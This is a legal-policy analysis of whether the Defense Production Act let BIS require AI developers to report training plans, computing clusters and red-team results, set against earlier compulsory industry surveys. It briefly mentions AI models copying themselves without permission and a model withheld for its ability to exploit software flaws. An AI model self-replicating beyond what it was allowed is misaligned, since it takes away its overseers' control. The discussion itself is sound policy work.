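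BIS could have supported the first premise better. It quoted the Act's definition of national defense but left out the sentence that adds emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) points out the gap and suggests that BIS mention critical infrastructure, as the 2023 AI order had done. A red-team test that shows a model finding flaws in power grid software falls more naturally under protecting infrastructure than under supplying the defense industry. Emergency preparedness might help justify reporting on biological weapons, because the Stafford Act, which Morrison Foerster quotes, defines it to include measures that prepare for the effects of a hazard on civilians. But the DPA counts only preparedness activities conducted under Title VI of that law,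 so the Commerce Department would have to connect its survey to them.

The arguments support different questions, so a court could accept some and reject others. If it accepted only the argument about supply, BIS could still ask who was training large models and where the clusters were. BIS could not require the red-team results on biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were the most relevant to the White House's stated wish to know that AI systems were safe before their release. None of the arguments easily covers the open-ended category BIS added for any other information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

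### The Institute for Law & AI on the rule and on litigation

A month after BIS published the proposal, Bullock (2024) defended its legality for the same institute in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. In Bullock's view, critics could reasonably call the use of the DPA bad policy, but it was "much harder" to argue reasonably that the rule was unlawful. Nothing in the Act requires a survey to end or limits the government to using the Act to increase defense production.

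Bullock added that presidents of both parties had long used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas in its energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. But each of these uses rested on its own provision. Baker traces the California orders to a part of Title I about maximizing energy supplies, which requires three special presidential findings, and the reviews of foreign purchases to section 721. The examples show that Congress did not confine the Act to weapons, but not how far section 705 extends when no more specific provision mentions the subject.

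The institute's working paper, written before BIS had published its reasoning, was more guarded. It called the public arguments against the reports "legally dubious", but it also described the use of section 705 as aggressive by historical standards and raised "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach". It found the indefinite duty to report unusual, because earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment. Bullock acknowledged this difference in October but treated it mostly as an advantage, because BIS could change its questions as AI changed. The paper's support was also limited to reporting. Its short answer was that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI.

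Bullock also predicted that nobody was likely to challenge the rule in court for now. A lawsuit would probably have to come from a company the rule covered, and the leading developers did not seem to want one. Anthropic had asked BIS for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only for the purpose stated in the order. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

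The prediction was never really tested, because BIS never issued a final rule that a company could challenge. Bullock had allowed for the possibility that a new administration would drop the proposal. The companies' attitude is also weak evidence of what the law allows. A company may comply with a demand it thinks unlawful because complying costs little, or because it doesn't want to quarrel with an agency that also controls its exports.

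Unchallenged use of the Act can still carry some weight in later arguments. Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, cites section 4.2 as evidence that the DPA "already applies to AI", and thinks it makes it harder for a developer to deny that the Act reaches AI at all. But he stresses that this does not make every demand lawful. The episode established only that one administration read the Act this way and that developers answered its survey.

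### Support for the policy

Much of the support for the rule in 2024 concerned its merits as policy, and a reader can accept that case without accepting that BIS had the authority to issue the rule. Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that governments need reliable, current information about advanced AI to respond well to the new risks it creates. On policy, Bullock argued that most of the more ambitious proposals for regulating AI would require officials to collect and interpret safety information, and that the rule would give BIS experience in doing so. Under voluntary commitments, by contrast, companies choose what to share and when.

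The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a submission from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called the rule a promising first step but asked for much more. The institute wanted companies to report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them, because a quarterly report could arrive too late. It also wanted the raw data from red-team tests and anonymized profiles of the testers, so that officials could judge how demanding each company's tests were. Averages can hide the results that matter most. In the institute's example, 100 biologists find that a model makes them 10 percent better on average at producing a weapon, but ten of them gain 20 percent and ten gain nothing. A single success by one of those who gained most could be catastrophic.

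The Future of Life Institute also proposed a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, and suggested that a cluster threshold of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the proposed figure, might be better. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The registry would be intrusive, but section 705 probably supports it better than it supports requiring the raw test data, because counting chips resembles the usual survey of industrial capacity. The submission does not argue that the Act authorizes any of this. It repeatedly mentions the national defense, but it describes the purpose of the reports as protection against capabilities that threaten "the rights and safety of the public". That is a good reason to want the reports, but it is broader than the Act's definition of national defense.

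The Center for AI Policy's argument followed the Act's terms more closely. It said the reports would show whether innovation was meeting military needs, and suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's AI office to learn what those needs were. It backed the quarterly schedule and the use of computing power as an interim threshold, and recommended an encrypted platform for the answers. It warned that reporting could not guarantee responsible behavior, since companies might still release models without enough testing. The center supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, and Bullock also thought such a law would be ideal.

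## The case that the Act does not reach AI oversight

Most, but not all, of the people who argued that the DPA could not support the AI reports wanted less regulation of AI. Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against presidents' use of emergency powers, asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule. The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which argues for smaller government, attacked the 2023 AI order in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. By contrast, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider it sound policy to require developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models. They still concluded, drawing partly on Mehra's account of the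 Act, that the DPA was too likely to fail in court to serve as the basis for such a system.

### No program to administer

Section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. Mehra concedes that this wording gives the President a lot of discretion, but argues that the information must still serve the Act's purposes, above all the supply of goods and services critical to national defense. On this view, the AI reports served no such purpose because the government was not using the Act to get more AI. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) likewise argues that "there is no shortfall to remedy". Mehra adds that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order.

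In a 2023 op-ed in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, Kimbrell and Czerniawski also complained that the order did not explain how the government would use the reports. BIS did not publish an explanation until September 2024, months after companies had answered its first survey.

The best reply is that officials survey an industry partly to find out whether they need a program. If they had to set up the program first, they would be deciding whom to subsidize before they knew who made what. High revenue also does not prove that supply is secure, because an industry can earn a great deal from the public and still be unable or unwilling to give the military what it needs.

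The critics are right, though, that the AI collection began unusually. BIS surveys normally start with a request from an agency that depends on the product, such as the health department's request for the survey of drug ingredients. The AI reports started with a White House order, which did not name any agency that needed the models.

A related objection is that the Act is for emergencies. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Raimondo that Congress meant the DPA for wartime munitions supply, that the country was not at war, and that the AI companies had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". Raimondo answered the supply chain point by saying that defense now depends on technology such as AI, semiconductors and drones, but she did not answer the point about war.

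The statute's text is a better answer to the point about war. Mehra and Mark and Scher both base their account of the Act's purpose on a Title I provision about keeping critical components and technology available "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". That list begins with peacetime. In the Congress that began in January 2025, a U.S. House hearing considered a bill to make the President declare a national emergency before using certain Title I powers. The bill would have been unnecessary if the Act already required a declaration, and the bill's title doesn't mention the information power.

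### Goods and social risks

Mehra argues mainly that Congress wrote the DPA to obtain things. The Act's statement of policy refers to the "adequacy of productive capacity and supply", and Titles I and III give the President ways to secure both. Eisenhower used the Act to expand mining for the national stockpile, and Ford used it to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Mark and Scher likewise describe the DPA as a tool for increasing supply, not for setting safety rules. In February 2024, attorneys general from twenty states, led by Utah's, argued that the Act lets the government encourage the production of AI but not regulate its development, as Fox News reported.

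Mehra reads the 2023 AI order as having very different aims. Mehra quotes passages about ethical development, labels for AI-generated content, discrimination, job losses and competition, and concludes that the reports had no clear connection to national defense.

Those passages come from the order's opening sections, which set out general aims for a long document that mostly did not rely on the DPA. Section 4.2 stated its own purpose, which included national defense, and none of the four dangers it named concerned discrimination, jobs or competition. The White House's stated wish to know that AI systems were safe before their release would have been better evidence for critics, because that is the aim of a product safety agency.

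Mehra's own reading of "national defense" also covers much of what the reports were about. It includes protecting the country's digital infrastructure, and Mehra gives defending power grids against cyberattacks as an example of national security. It also includes preparing for deliberate attacks such as terrorism. A test of whether a model can help someone attack a grid or make a pathogen fits within both.

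The remaining objection is that the threats were speculative. Mehra argues that the Act deals with crises that are under way or foreseeable. NTU doubted that even the most advanced models could pose the dangers described in the order, and pointed to an unclaimed $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Ball and Frazier report that in 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a person 20 hours. The forecast behind the cyber questions has therefore come true, but officials had only the forecast when they sent the survey in January 2024.

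Mehra also objects that the order sought "abstract knowledge", whereas the Act had always dealt with tangible needs. This is the weakest part of the brief, because Title I covers services as well as materials, and the Act defines materials to include technical information that goes with them. Mehra's own examples include Carter's funding of research into synthetic fuels and Reagan's support for the design of fiber optics and microelectronics. In those cases, however, the government paid for research and did not demand the results of research that companies had paid for themselves.

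Supporters can point out that Title VII already contains a power unrelated to obtaining goods, the review of foreign takeovers. But Congress wrote out that power at length, with its own procedures. It has written nothing similar in the DPA about products that might be dangerous, so a court could reasonably infer that Congress did not mean the Act to cover them.

### What a safety test shows about an industry

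Mehra suspects that the information would mainly have helped officials design future regulation rather than use the Act. Red-team results are the best evidence for this, because they show almost nothing about how many models American companies can build or how quickly.

The reply starts from the wording of the 2003 sentence, which authorizes studies of the industrial base's "capabilities" to support the national defense. "Capabilities" is broader than "capacity", and a military buyer cares about what a product can do as well as how many are available. Bullock and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they claim that safety testing is an ordinary part of manufacturing.

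The reply works for most of the four dangers listed in the order. Tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or act on the world through software tools, also measure skills that the Defense Department might want to buy. Self-replication is a question of reliability, because a model that copies itself without permission would be defective for any customer.

Biological weapons are the exception. The United States renounced them in 1969, so the military couldn't buy a model's skill at helping to make them. BIS would have to justify its questions about that skill with its other argument, about preparing for an attack.

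### A study or a standing duty

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the proposed rule would impose "ongoing and indefinite" reporting. This objection is stronger than those about emergencies or tangible goods, because it applies even if AI counts as national defense. The 2003 sentence authorizes "industry studies", and a study normally ends, but BIS proposed to add a permanent reporting duty to its regulations on "Industrial Base Surveys".

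The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for reports once or twice a year. Either change would have reduced the work, but companies would still have had a standing duty to report, with no end date.

Supporters can answer that the first sentence of section 705 does not mention studies. It lets the President act "by regulation" and require "the keeping of such records", and both phrases suggest ongoing duties. The Act also requires defense agencies to assess the industrial base continuously, which would be hard to do with one questionnaire.

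But the first sentence also limits inquiries to what the Act's enforcement or administration requires. In 1950 the Act included price, wage and credit controls, which the government could not have enforced without regular reports and records. Under Title I, officials may still need a contractor's records to check that it filled a priority order on time. No comparable program applied to AI developers. So BIS would again have to show what the reports helped to administer if it based the quarterly duty on the first sentence, or explain how a study could continue indefinitely if it relied on the 2003 sentence.

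BIS could try to get around this by sending a new survey every quarter. The companies would notice little difference, but the government would face more checks than under a standing rule. Section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry and to confirm that no agency already has adequate data. The President's budget office also reviews each questionnaire. With a standing rule, BIS could make its basic justification once and rely on it for years, even if the reasons for collecting the information had weakened.

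NTU went further and called the 2023 AI order a "backdoor licensing regime". That description is wrong, because section 4.2 gave officials no power over a model's release. NTU's concern makes more sense as a prediction that officials who regularly receive alarming results will eventually want the power to act on them, though they would still need a law granting it.

### If AI counts, what does not?

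NTU also warned that a president could declare any industry "tangentially related to national defense" and then subject it to central planning. Grabow (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Act as a whole in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calling the Act a general-purpose tool with an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

BIS's argument about supply rested on defense manufacturers' future dependence on large AI models. One objection is that those manufacturers also depend on trucks, electricity, accounting software and office cleaning, so if dependence is enough, the government can send compulsory questionnaires to almost every business in the country.

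Part of the reply is that Congress chose this breadth. It added energy production to the definition of national defense in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Existing surveys also reach suppliers several steps removed from any weapon. Because answering questions is a modest burden, a court might accept a more distant connection to national defense for a questionnaire than for an order to hand over goods. But the Act has only one definition of national defense, so a broad reading adopted for surveys could later support a compulsory order under Title I.

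A better reply distinguishes AI from office cleaning or accounting software by its potential to help someone attack a power grid, for example. An official who relies on a model's ability to cause a national emergency, and not just on its usefulness to defense manufacturers, can cover AI without covering every supplier. This misuse argument gives a court a clearer stopping point than the supply argument does, although critics have focused on it as the part of the government's case furthest from the Act's traditional purpose.

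The critics' proposals also suggest that the present text is broad. NTU asked Congress to define the Act's uses more narrowly, and Kimbrell and Czerniawski wanted tighter definitions or no renewal. These requests make more sense if the Act is too broad than if it plainly excludes AI, though people sometimes ask for a clearer law when they think the existing one already supports them.

### The intermediate view

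Some take a middle position, that BIS can lawfully survey AI developers but that a permanent system of oversight needs new legislation. They disagree about how much BIS can do under existing law.

Bullock and colleagues found the indefinite duty to report unusual but did not call it unlawful. They objected more firmly to licensing, writing that a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology should almost never come from the executive branch alone. They considered whether the government could use Title I to create something similar, by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that met its conditions or by ordering other companies to prioritize different work. They judged this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely, since no administration had used the power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War.

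Mark and Scher also distinguish reporting from restriction, but they are less sure that the Act authorizes the reports. They say section 705 might let the government require computing providers to report large training runs, but note that this would not restrict the release of any model. They add that, on a generous reading, Title I might let officials make cloud companies give priority to customers the government had vetted. They think the Act goes no further, because Congress wrote Title I to secure resources for defense, not to keep them from anyone. Officials could call advanced chips scarce, but not a model's weights, which anyone who has them can copy.

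Ball and Frazier accept that the Commerce Department can assess the industrial base and look for weak points in supply chains. But they say that making a company give the government its model for testing before release does not fit neatly into any of the Act's powers. The government's best response would be that section 705 also allows it to inspect "property". The inspection would still have to help administer the Act, though, and testing models to decide whether the public should have them would not do that.

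None of these writers objects to a single questionnaire about who is training large models, on what hardware and with what security. They would probably disagree about the indefinite quarterly duty. For anyone who hoped the reports would last, the explicit authorization from Congress that the Center for AI Policy wanted would have offered some protection with little downside.

### What better drafting would have fixed

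Mehra thinks the DPA has some use for AI. The brief lists three things that a lawful order would need: a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a focus on specific threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. Mehra takes the first from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case about an order that President Clinton issued under federal purchasing law. The appeals court struck down that order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case is weaker authority for a general test than Mehra suggests. The list is still a sensible guide to drafting an order.

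If the White House had ordered a single survey at the Defense Department's request, the order could have named the threats, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights, and identified the officials who would use the answers to plan purchases and defenses. The survey could have asked about training plans, computing clusters, security, and tests of models' reliability and hacking ability, and left out BIS's open-ended category for other information.

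Critics could then no longer say that the government had no use for the reports or that the real concerns were discrimination and jobs. The complaint about an indefinite duty would not apply to a single survey. Mehra would still worry that disclosure rules slow American companies down, but a single survey would take even less staff time than the quarterly system.

Mehra even expects courts to defer to a president who makes AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. In the brief, then, Mehra objects to the order's purposes, not to compulsory disclosure itself. One of Mehra's examples of a lawful mandate would require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI. That mandate would be more intrusive than the 2023 AI order, which did not make companies run any tests, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Act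 exists to obtain goods.

Better drafting would not have removed every objection. The biological weapons results would still have needed a separate justification based on emergency preparedness. If the White House had required current information every quarter, the objection to a standing duty would have applied again. No wording could have allowed the government to use a power to collect information to approve models or stop their release.

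The Trump administration faced that last limit in 2026, when it wanted early access to powerful models. Its June 2 order set up a voluntary process in which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive a model, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Four months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although the administration had not published the framework. A voluntary system avoids the critics' objections to the DPA because it doesn't use the Act to compel anyone, but it leaves the government without a remedy under section 705 if a developer declines to take part.

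## Earlier compulsory surveys under the Act and what they prove

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its AI reporting rule in September 2024, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who ran the agency, said it would build on a "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". That history offers more precedent for what BIS wanted from AI developers than critics usually acknowledge. But nearly all of BIS's past surveys were one-time questionnaires sent to companies it had picked, and most concerned supply. The clearest examples of regular compulsory reports date from the Korean War, when officials needed them to run economic controls that Congress later ended.

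### Records for the Korean War controls

In January 1951 the government froze most prices at the highest level each seller had charged during a base period of a little over five weeks. Each seller therefore had its own ceilings, which an inspector could check only against that seller's books. The regulation required sellers to preserve records of their base-period prices and list their ceilings. Employers who wanted to raise pay beyond the standard limits had to apply to the Wage Stabilization Board with supporting figures.

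Under the Controlled Materials Plan, a system of production controls that began in July 1951, the government divided steel, copper and aluminum between military and civilian uses. Every quarter, manufacturers had to tell officials how much metal they needed for a coming quarter and what they would make with it. Officials added up the requests, compared them with the expected supply and gave each manufacturer an allotment.

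This is the best precedent for quarterly AI reports. Congress has hardly changed section 705's wording on reports and records since 1950, so supporters can argue that the section has allowed regular reporting from the start.

Officials used the Korean War filings directly in their decisions. A manufacturer that did not apply got no metal, and a seller's records could show that it had overcharged. An AI developer that reported a planned training run on April 15 would have received nothing in return, and the report would not have required any official to make a decision. Price and wage controls ended on April 30, 1953, as Neenan and Nicastro record, and the price lists were then no longer needed for enforcement.

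### Four decades of industry surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security has carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, or about four surveys a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, its page for companies that had received a chip survey. A paper the bureau filed in 2022 gives a lower figure of nearly 100 surveys and assessments in 30 years. The counts may differ because one study can use several questionnaires. The subjects have included rocket propulsion, health care products, strategic materials, the underwater transducers used in sonar, and AI. Baker notes that the government published an assessment of the American AI industry in 1994, but doesn't say whether companies had to answer questions for it.

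The general clearance held by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows for 28,000 survey responses a year, but its 2025 renewal paper lists only five surveys since the previous approval. BIS planned to send the microelectronics survey to about 1,000 organizations. Unless the others were far larger, BIS used a small part of its allowance.

The renewal paper does not report how many companies actually answer. To estimate the cost, BIS assumed that 75 percent of the forms, or 21,000 out of 28,000, would come back, but it did not explain that figure. Some of the other 7,000 would have gone to companies that had closed or had no connection with the subject, which BIS can exempt. Even so, its estimate assumes that a quarter of the recipients of a compulsory form will not return it.

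Neither the renewal paper nor the question page gives a count of subpoenas, court orders, fines or prosecutions, so nobody outside the government can say how often BIS has penalized a company for ignoring a survey. Such penalties have probably been rare. Baker found a "surprising lack of litigation" under the Act outside the review of foreign investment, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. If the government had regularly taken companies to court over questionnaires, some of those cases should appear in the law reports.

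BIS seems to get its answers mainly by helping companies finish the form. It budgeted about $1.26 million for the microelectronics survey, including about $797,000 for "compliance support", more than twice the cost of the staff assigned to the study. BIS did not define the term, but its instructions for the chip survey suggest what the work involves. In them, BIS encourages companies to send in an incomplete draft before the deadline so that staff can comment on it, accepts estimates, and tells companies not to seek missing data from their suppliers.

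Companies have reasons besides the law to answer these surveys. When the government surveyed manufacturers in November 2026, *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, noted that the recipients probably depended on military business, so refusing would hurt them. The article predicted that they would answer, some "with trepidation" about handing over their secrets. The leading AI developers depended much less on military contracts in early 2024, though BIS also controlled exports of the chips and technology they cared about.

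### The closest cases

In 2011, the Commerce Department used section 705 to make telecommunications companies report what foreign-made hardware and software their networks contained and whether they had found unauthorized equipment. This survey is the best precedent for asking about danger instead of supply. Officials were worried about Chinese spying, so they were looking for a security weakness rather than measuring how much network equipment American factories could make. The companies also mostly served the public, as AI developers do.

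The resemblance is limited because the telecommunications companies were potential victims. The government asked them what a foreign supplier might have put into their systems. An equivalent question for an AI developer is whether foreign agents could reach its model weights, and the 2023 AI order did require developers to report how they protected those. The 2011 survey offers little support for asking whether a company's own product could help a customer make a pathogen.

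Few people seem to have understood the 2011 survey even years later. *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), the notice in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its new survey regulations, reproduces a comment from someone who had found one use of the Act in 2011, when the government "seized equipment from telecommunications companies for criminal charges". This was apparently a garbled reference to the survey. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the Act in connection with criminal charges, but did not mention the survey.

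In 2021, during the global chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked producers and users of chips about their inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, though the request is sometimes confused with a compulsory survey. Commerce Secretary Raimondo warned publicly that she might compel answers if companies held back. The department received more than 150 responses and reported in January 2022 that the median stock of chips held by users had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. The threat seems to have helped, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said it had left out data on individual customers. Because the department never carried out the threat, the episode does not show what the Act would have allowed it to demand.

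Congress itself ordered the 2022 microelectronics survey in section 9904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which required the Secretary of Commerce to assess the industry with a mandatory survey under section 705. Lawyers can cite this to show that Congress knew about BIS's surveys and approved of them enough to order one. They can also cite it to show that Congress can write a specific instruction when it wants information about a particular technology, and that it wrote none for AI.

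The results led to another survey. In December 2023, *Commerce Department Announces Industrial Base Survey of American Semiconductor Supply Chain* said that a survey of chip sourcing, including older chips, would start in January. Cars, medical devices and weapons use these "mature-node" chips, which are made with older manufacturing processes. BIS wanted to know how many of those in American products came from China, whose subsidized factories might drive other producers out of the market. It surveyed companies that made, assembled or distributed products containing chips, and companies that designed or supplied older chips made in China. They had 30 days to respond, and BIS expected the work to take 12 to 16 hours.

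The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran this survey at the same time as the AI one. Like the AI survey, it began without a request from a military agency. BIS said that the Secretary of Commerce had asked for it after reading the microelectronics findings. The AI collection was therefore less unusual in its origin than critics suggested, although in this case the Secretary was following up an earlier study of the same industry.

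The chip survey's purpose also had little to do with military buying. The government said it would use the results to shape policy on the semiconductor supply chain and to promote "a level playing field" with Chinese producers. Mehra's complaint that the AI reports would mostly help officials design future policy applies almost as well to this survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that companies using the chips had limited knowledge of where they came from. Kharon's *US Companies Lack Visibility into Chinese Made Legacy Chip Supply Chains* reports that 97 chip users answered, across six industrial categories. That is a modest number for a compulsory survey about parts in so many products, though BIS had approached only a sample.

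The most recent survey shows that the government still uses this power after the end of the AI order. In November 2026 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, and BIS launched a section 705 survey of about 500 companies in additive manufacturing (3D printing). The military wants printed parts for repairs and for components that are hard to buy, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), which closely follows the department's release. Each part must first be qualified, which means showing that the raw material, the machine's calibration, the software and the finished shape are all sound. Qualification can take years, and small companies struggle to pay for it.

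BIS is asking about spending on equipment, machine use, supplies of powder and other feedstock, and software. The departments plan to use the answers to guide purchasing policy, common qualification standards and investment, and to write a joint strategy. The survey is good support for BIS's argument about reliability, since the government is again using section 705 to learn what hinders military use of a new technology. A survey about how developers test AI models for military equipment would have a similar purpose. But the 2026 survey concerns the cost and delay of proving that parts work, and nothing in the published description suggests that companies have to report what a criminal could print.

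The table sets these cases beside the two AI collections.

| Collection | How often | Who answered or had to answer | What the government asked about | Stated purpose | Use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War controls, 1951–1953 | Continuing records, quarterly requests for metal | Most sellers, employers and manufacturers | Prices, pay, materials needed | Enforce limits and share out scarce metal | Enforcement and allotments |
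| Telecommunications, 2011 | Once | Telecommunications companies | Foreign-made equipment and software, unauthorized devices | Detect foreign spying | Little is public |
| Chip shortage, 2021 | Once, voluntary | Chip producers and users | Inventories, orders, bottlenecks | Ease the shortage | Public summary |
| Microelectronics, 2022 | Once | About 1,000 organizations | Capabilities, finances, research, suppliers | Assess the industry's support for defense | Report to Congress |
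| Older types of chip, January 2024 | Once | A sample of chip users and suppliers | Use of chips made in China | Secure the supply chain | Public report, chip policy |
| AI survey, January 2024 | Once, as a pilot | AI developers and computing providers | Training plans, clusters, red-team results | Safe and reliable AI, including for defense | One bullet point in a press release |
| Proposed AI rule, September 2024 | Every quarter, with no end date | Anyone above the thresholds, at most about 15 companies | The same, plus other safety and security information | Prepare the defense industry to use AI and counter its misuse | None, since the rule never took effect |
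| Additive manufacturing, November 2026 | One survey | About 500 companies | Equipment, materials, software | Make qualification cheaper and faster | Planned strategy, standards and investment |

### What had a precedent

Much of the AI collection was similar to these earlier surveys. BIS had often questioned companies that sold mostly to the public, and the chip survey of January 2024 reached makers of cars and medical devices. BIS had also surveyed software in a 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security. It had asked about security before too. The study of the C-17 transport plane covered cybersecurity spending, and the 2011 survey covered the companies' own networks in more depth.

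BIS also usually requests three years of past data and an estimate for the year ahead, according to its 2025 renewal paper, so a question about training plans for the next six months would not have been unusual. The answer would have had greater consequences under the proposed rule, though. In the chip survey, BIS told companies that it understood forecasts to be speculative and wanted only their best estimates. Under the proposed rule, a developer's plan to cross the threshold would itself have triggered the duty to notify BIS. *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Winston & Strawn, also notes that the proposal borrowed its definition of knowledge from export control law. Under that definition, a company can "know" something merely because it is aware of a high probability of it.

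The January 2024 AI survey therefore had precedent in the earlier surveys, except for its questions about dangerous capabilities. BIS sent it to companies it had identified, as it always had. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, says that major AI developers and computing providers had answered it. Apart from the questions about dangerous capabilities, a court that accepted the older surveys would find little to object to in this one.

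### What was new

The proposed rule differed from past surveys most clearly in what triggered the duty to report. Under the existing survey regulations, according to Winston & Strawn, no one has to report until BIS issues a survey. The proposed rule would have required each company to check its own plans against the thresholds and report to BIS without being asked.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does have some experience surveying everyone who meets a criterion. Its *Critical Facilities Survey* was mandatory for every location containing a facility that the Defense Security Service had cleared for classified work, and it covered everything done at the location, not just the classified part. But the government already had a list of those facilities because it had cleared them, and their owners had chosen to do classified work for it. No such list existed for training runs. The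 closest equivalent in the chip survey was an invitation to get in touch, for companies that had not heard from BIS but thought they should take part.

The AI rule would have put much the same questions to the same few companies every quarter, which was also new for this kind of survey. When the microelectronics study raised questions about Chinese chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a new study and sent out new forms. The Defense Department's supply chain is perhaps the closest to a continuing subject. The BIS *National Security Assessment* describes a "series" of surveys that would cover the supply chain sector by sector and tier by tier, with results that fed into the department's budget. That was a long program, but it worked through different parts of an industry.

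A BIS study normally combines the answers of many companies to describe an industry, and ends with a report 12 to 18 months after the request. With at most 15 companies in scope, and perhaps only two or three with a model of a certain kind, an average could reveal one company's figures. BIS could still have written a useful report for officials, but the collection would have been closer to supervising individual companies than to studying an industry. That weakens the government's reliance on the 2003 sentence about "industry studies".

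The biggest departure from the earlier surveys was the subject of the red-team questions. None of the surveys above required a company to report how much harm a customer could do with its product. Supporters can reasonably reply that few earlier products raised the question. A general-purpose model may be useful to a defense contractor and to a terrorist for the same reasons, and often only its developer has tested it for both. That explains why BIS wanted the information, but it does not make the older surveys precedents for collecting it.

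Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule would have much "bite", because it contained no penalties of its own and relied on the subpoena and the $10,000 fine that already applied to surveys. The firm also expected the reports to give officials early notice of work they might want to keep from China through export controls. BIS's surveys have long asked companies how export controls affect them, but using a company's answers to decide what it may export would be harsher than using them in a published study.

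### The weight of unchallenged practice

A long practice can help the government in court. The leading example is *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915). President Taft had closed oil-bearing public land that a statute had opened to private claims. The Supreme Court upheld his order largely because earlier presidents had issued more than 250 orders withdrawing public land over many decades, and Congress had known and never objected. The Court reasoned that people adjust to a long-standing practice, and that officials would hardly have continued it so openly if it had been unlawful.

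The argument that Congress has accepted the practice works for ordinary industrial base surveys, which BIS has run for about forty years. Congress confirmed the authority for them in 2003 and ordered one in the 2021 defense act. The government hardly needs the argument for these surveys, though, because it can rely on the text of the statute.

The argument that Congress accepted the practice is much harder to make for the novel parts of AI reporting. BIS sent one AI survey and said little about it, and the quarterly rule never took effect, so Congress had no practice to accept. Congress also had less opportunity to notice how BIS used its survey power. In the Act's early decades, the Joint Committee on Defense Production reviewed the programs under it, but Neenan and Nicastro note that Congress last funded the committee in 1977, before the modern surveys began. The many renewals since then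 are weak evidence of approval, because a number of them were short stopgap extensions that passed without any review of how BIS used section 705.

The government has long used section 705 to question private companies, but it has no long history of requiring them to report every quarter on the dangers of their products. Estevez's phrase about a long history was accurate for BIS's surveys in general. In a lawsuit, each side would describe the past practice in the way that suited it, and a judge would probably look for earlier demands that resembled the disputed one, as the earlier land orders resembled Taft's.

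Even a close match between an earlier survey and the AI reporting requirement would not settle whether the requirement is lawful. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the government pointed to earlier presidents who had seized businesses. Justice Black answered for the Court that, even if they had, Congress had not lost its power over the subject. The Court said again in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* in 1981 that "past practice does not, by itself, create power".

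The companies' forty years of silence don't show how many of BIS's questions would have survived a legal challenge, because a lawsuit was almost never worth the trouble. BIS estimates that an average response costs a company about $636 in staff time, and even a first letter from a lawyer would cost far more.

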